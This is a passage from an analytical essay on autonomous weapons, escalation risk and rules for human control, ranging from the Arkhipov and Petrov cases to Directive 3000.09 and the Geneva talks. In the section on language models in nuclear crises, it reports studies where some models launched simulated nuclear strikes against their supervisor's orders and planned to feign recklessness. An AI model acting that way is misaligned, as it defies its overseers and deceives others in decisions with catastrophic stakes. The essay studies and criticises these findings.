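where *n* is the number of attackers, *p* is the chance that each makes a mistake, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. In this example it is about 2 when *ρ* is 0, about 7 when *ρ* is 0.1, and about 22 when *ρ* is 1. Even a weak correlation makes bad days much worse.

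Human errors are more varied than machine errors, but only by degree. Soldiers' mistakes are correlated too. Nearly everyone in the control room of USS Vincennes accepted the same wrong label, and the army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system. Drones with the same software may not all make the same mistake, because the light, angle and background differ for each one. Still, one officer on Vincennes did suggest that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, whereas sending three more drones with the same software to check a doubtful target may only repeat the first drone's error.

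An enemy can also exploit a shared fault repeatedly. Different soldiers may not fall for the same trick, but one that defeats a drone will often defeat the rest until somebody changes the software. Ukrainian experts could read the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone because Russia had not encrypted it, and an enemy who finds the list of objects a drone looks for can tell what to disguise. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to prevent the enemy from copying and studying it.

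### Can testing, narrow missions and updates contain it?

Engineers can at least correct a shared fault everywhere at once. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and then they upgrade every station remotely. Until then, all the stations may miss the new type, but no army could retrain all its soldiers that quickly. Hardware takes longer to improve: Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a drone that could resist jamming.

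An update can introduce a new fault everywhere just as quickly. An army could reduce this risk by sending each update to a tenth of its drones first, or by using software from two different makers. But the first precaution would make most of the fleet wait for a useful correction, and the second would make the software harder to maintain.

A weapon with a narrow mission encounters fewer unfamiliar situations. Varenikova (2026), in The New York Times, reports dozens of AI-assisted strikes by Ukrainian interceptors on Shahed-type drones since the previous November. An incoming attack drone carries no people and has few bystanders near it in the air. If the software picks the wrong target, it will usually just waste an interceptor, though it could also hit a friendly aircraft, as the Tornado crew's deaths show. A drone that searches a town for "a military truck" has a much harder task, even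 with the same software.

Testing can find common faults, but it is poor at ruling out rare ones. If a weapon attacks 300 correct targets in a row, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 launches could include 100 attacks on the wrong target. The calculation also assumes that conditions in war will match those in the tests, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Hughes accepts that better data, testing and engineering will probably fix some of the weaknesses he describes, but not all.

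The evidence from Ukraine supports Gardner's argument better than Hughes's conclusion that AI and automation would make the fog of war "much worse". For a pilot whose video turns to static a few hundred metres from the target, terminal guidance removes more confusion than it adds.

Updates and tests also depend on someone finding out that the weapon made a mistake. A piloted drone usually sends back video until shortly before it hits, but one that attacks after losing its link may leave no record. Using another drone to film the attack, as was done with Lipa's, is a cheap partial remedy, provided that jamming does not stop that drone too.

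## Does human delay prevent escalation?

A drone that hits the wrong target in Ukraine adds to an existing war, but the same mistake between two armed states at peace could start one. Escalation means that a conflict spreads or becomes more violent, often because each side responds to what it thinks the other has done. If a person has to approve an attack, the delay gives someone a chance to notice a mistake before the other side responds to it. People who value this delay usually cite two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983. The sources support only part of the popular version, in which each man prevented a nuclear war by refusing to believe that it had begun.

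### On the tower of B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) reports that the American forces hunting them did not know about these torpedoes. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, whose batteries were almost flat. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described sailors fainting in temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and more than 60°C near the diesel engines.

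The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently called for the nuclear torpedo, but accounts disagree about where and when. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, says the submarine was underwater. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions beside the hull, then a much stronger one. By his account, Savitsky was exhausted and could not reach the General Staff. He told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Then he consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, calmed down and decided to surface.

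Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, relayed by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft and ships startled Savitsky with searchlights and gunfire when he came up to the conning tower. He thought they were attacking, ordered an urgent dive and called for the torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

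Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky had died by 1997, and in his talk that year Arkhipov left out both his own role and the nuclear torpedo. He did confirm 12 overflights and more than 300 shells. He also said that if the captain had dived "instinctively, without contemplation", nobody would have asked once underwater whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or past it. The best-known detail, that three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused, has weaker support. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) states that Maslennikov agreed to the launch and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. Orlov mentions a consultation, and Ketov does not mention a vote.

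If Ketov is right, Arkhipov doubted the attack because he could see the shells repeatedly missing, and a plane trying to sink a surfaced submarine would not keep missing it. Fear doesn't seem to have helped. Savitsky's fear and anger pushed him towards firing, while Arkhipov, who was in the same danger, had a better view and a few more seconds. Friction gave him some of those seconds, because a man was stuck on a stairway.

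A machine's response in Savitsky's place would have depended on how it was programmed. The standing instructions, as Arkhipov quotes them, allowed conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or in case of an armed attack on the submarine. A program that counted gunfire and explosions close to the hull as an armed attack would have fired. One that tracked the shells might have detected that they all missed. A program that required an order from Moscow for any nuclear weapon would not have fired the torpedo, because B-59 could not reach Moscow. Soviet nuclear weapons of the period had no locks to enforce such a rule, though a lock would have been safer than relying on whoever happened to be standing on the tower.

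### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Petrov's case is better documented. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. Podvig (2025) describes what followed in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite pictures did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the higher command post that he judged the alarm false. An investigation later attributed the alarm to software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

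Petrov had other reasons for doubt besides the pictures. A sudden attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he reasoned that the Americans would not start one with a handful of missiles. The satellite system, which the military had formally accepted only the previous December, was also known to raise false alarms.

We can illustrate how strong these reasons were with invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that the system would certainly detect one, and that it raised a false attack warning on one night in 1,000. False warnings would then outnumber true ones by 100 to 1. Suppose also that only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false warnings would show so few. The odds against a real attack rise to 2,500 to 1. A program could do this calculation, since it requires neither courage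 nor dread. But somebody would have had to think of including the enemy's likely plans in the program, and the software at Serpukhov-15 apparently only classified what the satellites detected.

Petrov's judgement was right, but he probably did not prevent a war. The alarm seems to have gone up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically, so he was not the only person who could stop it. Soviet forces also did not plan to launch on a warning. Podvig argues that the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before seeking that order. He concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated".

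The Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A state that can accept being hit first has less reason to fire early, as with the expendable robot at the checkpoint.

A rule-following system could therefore have been very safe or catastrophic, depending on the rule. A machine that followed actual Soviet procedure would have waited for explosions that never came, while one with orders to launch on warning would have started a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight. In the 1980s, Soviet planners considered a system in which a reserve command post would order a launch by itself, perhaps with no human in the loop, if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.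 The leadership did not support the idea enough, and the system never operated this way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable warning data, though Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

### Hesitation that turned out badly

We remember Arkhipov and Petrov because their doubts proved correct. An officer who doubts a real attack becomes the subject of an inquiry, as the watch on USS Stark did. We would need to count all the alarms, true and false, to judge whether human doubt is reliable.

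Some less famous false alarms suggest that disbelief was normal among Soviet officers. In January 1978, the commander of an early-warning radar in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm at every higher command centre, and the early-warning army's headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, according to Podvig, and officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake.

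That record is impressive, but all of these alarms were false, so an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have had a perfect one. It shows that officers were slow to believe an alarm, but not whether they would have recognised a real attack. The closest thing to a test with a real attack came on 7 December 1941, when two American privates at a radar station on Oahu, Hawaii, detected a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who knew that a flight of American bombers was due from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, and they reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour later. Tyler reasoned much as Petrov did. He had an innocent explanation available, and an innocent explanation was far more likely beforehand than an attack.

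Delay can also invite attack. If an enemy knows that approval takes 20 minutes, it can try to do its damage in 15. Planners who fear such a strike are tempted to delegate the decision to officers in the field or to a machine, and both sides can do this for defensive reasons. Hardened silos, hidden submarines and spare command posts reduce the temptation because they allow a country to respond even after it has been hit. But they are expensive, and not every weapon can be hidden. A ship has no comparable protection against a missile 20 seconds away, so the case for human delay is much weaker for the ship than for a nuclear arsenal.

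### Faster than leaders can intervene

Petrov had minutes to decide, but in the "flash war" that Paul Scharre warns of in *Army of None*, autonomous weapons on two sides start or widen a conflict before anyone can stop them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, describes how this might happen. During a crisis, two opposing swarms patrol close to each other. Each has to react almost instantly, because the one that waits may lose. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires. The other fires back, and the exchange spreads. Nobody could have tested the two swarms together beforehand, because neither country would let the other examine its software.

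The speed of responses matters most when each side tends to answer with a little more force than it received. If each response is 10 per cent larger than the one before, an exchange that begins with one shot passes 1,000 shots per response after 73 responses. That takes about 37 seconds if each response takes half a second, and about 12 hours if leaders on each side take ten minutes over each one. During those 12 hours, one leader is likely to telephone the other. If each response is 10 per cent smaller than the last, the exchange dies out at either speed. Human delay therefore gives people time to change how they are responding, but it does not stop escalation by itself.

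Scharre draws a comparison with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official account by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when recent trading volume was higher, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so sped up the selling program. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Economists still dispute how much the selling program was to blame.

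The crash shows that programs can interact in ways that none of their owners intended. But it ended when the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the stock exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. In a war, there is no authority that both sides obey to impose a pause, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed. In other respects, markets are more vulnerable to runaway interactions. A program can sell again in a millisecond, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and eventually runs out of ammunition. Trading programs were also designed to be connected to one another, while most weapons are not connected to a nuclear arsenal. A flash war between two swarms might end within a minute, causing heavy damage but leaving leaders to decide how to respond.

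An army can create its own version of the five-second pause by limiting how many shots a swarm may fire before someone has to renew its permission, or by keeping the swarm out of areas where it would meet the other side's swarm. These limits help even if only one side adopts them, because an exchange of fire requires both sides to take part. However, a swarm that stops to wait for permission may be destroyed by one that keeps firing, and commanders will be especially reluctant to set such limits in crises, when the limits matter most.

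The RAND Corporation tested some of these ideas in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. Players acted out a future confrontation between China and the United States and its allies, in which autonomous weapons were common. They signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. The speed of the weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation like the one Arkhipov is supposed to have recognised. One game with imagined technology can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

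### Language models in a nuclear crisis

More recent simulations replace the human players with large language models. In an early one, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now obsolete, play the leaders of imaginary countries and choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed some escalation, though peaceful actions were more common and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

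In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports much higher rates of nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

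In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for use on or near the battlefield. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position.

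All-out nuclear war happened three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule, meant to imitate the fog of war, that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. Only that player learned that it was an accident. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe action short of all-out war, once a final nuclear warning and once a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, and the rule escalated it to all-out war. In these games, friction caused escalation even though no frightened person was involved. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and the models sometimes planned to exploit them, for instance by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

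Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. In games with no time limit, it used them only about one time in six and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain some of the change. Still, it makes sense that a player would stop waiting once waiting guaranteed defeat, and human leaders with a deadline face the same pressure.

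The games without a time limit also support the claim that delay invites attack. GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled restraint and then followed through, and its opponents came to treat escalation as safe. But when it played against a copy of itself, the game ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear posturing. Restraint backfired unless the opponent was also restrained, and a leader in a real crisis may not know whether the opponent is.

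Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that weighed on Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If we knew that was the reason, it would be the best evidence in the debate that fear restrains killing. He also suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because people have never had to decide whether to cross that threshold in a nuclear crisis that went as badly as his games did.

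The design of the game probably also explains part of the result. Every game had a winner, the states were fictional, and some players were told that they might not get another opportunity. The instructions also gave leaders personalities, including a taste for risk. A model that chose nuclear weapons may have been acting out its assigned role. There was no comparison group of people playing the same games.

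A later study with a different design found that nuclear use was rare. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country was making the decision, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

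The two results are closer than they look, because a long game gives players many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes some 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The remaining gap, from 47 to 95 per cent, must come from other differences, such as rivalry, mounting losses and the goal of winning. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole gap. The rate of nuclear use in either study applies to a model in a particular set-up, and is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

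The answers were also unstable, which makes the models a poor basis for a decision that nobody can reverse. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases the attempts included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though this may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

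Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the models could choose only from a fixed list, which did not include asking for more information or consulting an ally, and that they collected no answers from human experts. Asking for more information is one of the main things people do when they hesitate, so a test without that option cannot measure hesitation. Neither study put a person between the model's recommendation and the weapon, so neither tested whether human delay would have prevented the escalation.

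### When no soldiers are at risk

Delay is of little use if leaders calmly decide to fight. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that leaders will do so more often if they can risk machines instead of soldiers. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, helps to explain how this could happen. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, either is equally likely to win a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 20, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20). Each would accept any deal that gives it at least 30, so one side's share could be anywhere from 30 to 70. If machines cut that side's losses to 5, it will demand at least 45, and the range shrinks to between 45 and 70. If both sides have such machines, it shrinks to between 45 and 55. A deal is still better for both than war, but a smaller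 misjudgment of what the other side will accept could now prevent one.

Some evidence suggests that casualties restrain democracies. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties increased tenfold. Later research found that the public also cares whether the war is likely to succeed. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits wars without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that American forces had suffered no casualties and faced little risk of any. The administration could make this argument even though most of the aircraft had pilots on board. Autonomous weapons would allow leaders to make it in more wars, including some on the ground.

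A war with fewer casualties still costs money and loses allies, and an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may attack cities instead. An autocrat who pays little attention to casualties will not act very differently when they fall. I expect lower casualties to matter most for small interventions by rich democracies against opponents who can't strike back, and least between nuclear powers.

Leaders can also find it easier to hold back from escalating when the aircraft they lose has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. In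 the wargames reported in Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), military officers and other security professionals also retaliated less severely for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

But a drone that is easier to lose is also easier to send and to shoot at. Iran might not have fired on a crewed aircraft. If drones led to four times as many incidents, each a tenth as likely to lead to war, the total risk would fall by more than half. If they led to twenty times as many, it would double. Nobody has good figures for either quantity. The lower risk per incident also largely disappears when an unmanned weapon kills people on the other side, because that side then has its own deaths to respond to.

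### Promises about nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had made this statement together.

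A government that does not want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons loses little by promising to leave the decision to humans, but it may be tempted to break that promise. Research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Payne cites, suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because a leader has less chance to back down. The Soviet planners who considered automatic retaliation had a similar idea, since they proposed to warn the enemy when they switched it on.

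The commitments also cover only the final decision. Software can still classify the alarm, summarise the intelligence and draft the options that a president sees, and a president with a few minutes to decide may have little else to go on. The commitments don't stop autonomous conventional weapons from starting the fight that leads to the nuclear decision, either. Other governments can't easily check whether a state is keeping its commitment, because command systems are among its best-guarded secrets. They can more easily count its silos and submarines, which gives them some idea of whether its leaders could safely wait.

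## What do current rules require of the human?

Several nuclear-armed states have said people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but governments have promised much less about drones and ships' guns. Rules for conventional weapons mostly make sure somebody is responsible for an attack, which is easier than making sure somebody could refuse it. To refuse, a person needs time before the weapon strikes, information beyond what the machine has used, and the authority to say no. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority, but they had about one minute and hardly any information except the label on their screen.

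### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The person may therefore make the required judgement before the weapon has found anything to attack. The service also states that the requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

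The directive limits how long a decision to attack remains valid. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows how much this leaves open. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If the commander had allowed an hour and a wide area, the swarm would still be within its limits, even though nobody had looked at the area since the tanks moved. The directive also sets no minimum time for a person to consider an attack.

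The directive's rules on information are stricter, but they mostly concern the weapon. Controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. These rules might have prevented the second Patriot accident, if Scharre is right that the crew set off the launch without realising it. They would have done less to help the crew that shot at the Tornado, who needed a second source of evidence about the aircraft, which the directive does not require.

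The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This clearly covers a malfunction, but less clearly covers a weapon that works as designed but relies on an incorrect record. The directive gives operators no separate right to refuse an attack they have doubts about, and relies on their duty to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

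The most demanding requirement applies long before any attack. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve it again before troops use it. They check, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. These officials can refuse, and they have far more than 20 seconds to think. But they judge a type of weapon and cannot know which van or radar it will find. The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but doesn't define those levels, so the officials have to decide how many mistakes to accept.

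Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, as long as they target equipment rather than people. A Phalanx firing at missiles is exempt, but an autonomous gun that fired at people approaching a checkpoint would not be. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, when a hurried decision is most likely.

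The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out most software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues instead that the whole AI-enabled chain, from combining sensor data to deciding what to strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Minab strike supports that argument. The Tomahawks that hit the school did not need to choose a target, so no rule about autonomous missiles would have made a difference.

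### Doctrine moves ahead of the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and, in a story carried by NDTV, quoted from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

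This would put people on the loop, so an attack would proceed if they hesitated. The chapter is a forecast, though, and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and includes new material on reducing harm to civilians. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. Commanders stay responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use, which is a reason to be careful but does not give their staff more time to check targets.

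The doctrine suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to confirm what each has collected. This might improve the information available, but only if the platforms observed the target separately rather than drawing on the same old database entry.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This could be true of current practice even though the doctrine expects that practice to change. But the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the department could change its practice without changing the directive. The statement also doesn't define which decisions are "critical", so its scope is unclear.

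### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command.

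The memorandum never mentions human judgement. It criticises rival states for showing little regard for "appropriate human oversight", which suggests that the White House wants some oversight. It also requires AI to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop with a working stop button would satisfy this definition. Perhaps an officer who learned of a wrong attack only afterwards, and corrected the software before the next one, would satisfy it too.

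As of early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. One may still exist, because the law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but not the public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

### What Congress has passed, and what it has not

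Congress has so far legislated on what the Pentagon must tell it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2024 created the 30-day notice. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's review. These laws make it harder to field such a weapon without Congress knowing, but they don't help the operator who has to decide whether to stop it.

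A draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would do much more. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which the committee finished on 10 June. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but then lists what a weapon must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene in an attack or end it
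- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and forbid using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It still calls for the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Of all the American texts, this one comes closest to securing a real chance to refuse, because it covers both authority and information, but it sets no minimum time. Much would also depend on how officials read the second item in the list. A drone in Ukraine may have a working stop command that fails when a jammer cuts the link a kilometre from the target. The rule would change little if officials accepted a stop command that the enemy can block, but rejecting such commands could forbid the weapons that armies want because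 of jamming.

The draft would also set up a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because researchers could use the reports to start counting how often supervisors catch a mistake. However, the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate vote to begin debate on its version failed that month, and the Senate has not debated it since. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a Democratic majority will have to start again in the new Congress.

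The Pentagon has set firmer dates for the organisation meant to bring these weapons into wide use. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a single headquarters to oversee the armed forces' scattered drone programmes, with a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

### A supplier that refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set a stricter rule than the directive. The Pentagon has used Claude on classified networks, including in operations against Iran. In February 2026 the two fell out, partly because Anthropic would not agree to the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

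If tests one day showed that a model made fewer mistakes than soldiers did, only the second of these reasons would still apply.

The Pentagon says a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is close to what Anthropic was asking for. The dispute still matters because a contract requiring this practice would be more binding than a statement describing it, and the new doctrine expects that the practice may have to change.

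The government also has reasons that have little to do with autonomy. The June memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. It refers to the constitutional chain of command, in which elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

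The worry that a company might switch off its model in the middle of a war is serious, because soldiers could die while they looked for a replacement. A condition that both sides know about before the contract starts is less dangerous, because the army can buy another model for the forbidden job, and the memorandum already tells it to use several suppliers. But this also means that one company's refusal cannot keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces.

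Anthropic's condition would also guarantee little to the person it protects. An officer who approved each of a model's proposals after 20 seconds would be making the final decision, but he would lack the time, and probably the information, to make it well.

### Two more years in Geneva

An international rule would bind the companies' customers on every side. The main place to negotiate one has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The United Nations had wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico and NPR, reports that negotiators instead announced a deal on 21 November after a week of talks. The treaty's 128 countries will "elaborate" an instrument, and their experts are due to report in 2028. The decision does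 not require the instrument to be legally binding, so the result could be a treaty or a list of suggestions.

The convention works by consensus, which lets a single country block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, prevented formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries talked informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Countries that favoured firm rules, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year.

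Britain opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons but still supports human control. In a 2022 policy paper, its Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This standard is similar to the American one, which also leaves the amount of involvement to be decided case by case.

China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but it defined them very narrowly. Its working paper listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it develops by itself in ways people do not expect. The paper seems to imply that a weapon must have all five to count, in which case an off switch would be enough to exclude it. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five, so China would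 give up almost nothing by banning such weapons.

Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Ukraine reportedly bars AI from the final stage of an engagement, which is the strictest rule among these four governments and stricter than anything in the American directive. But Ukraine also has one of the strongest reasons to relax this rule, and it reportedly tests drones that select their own targets.

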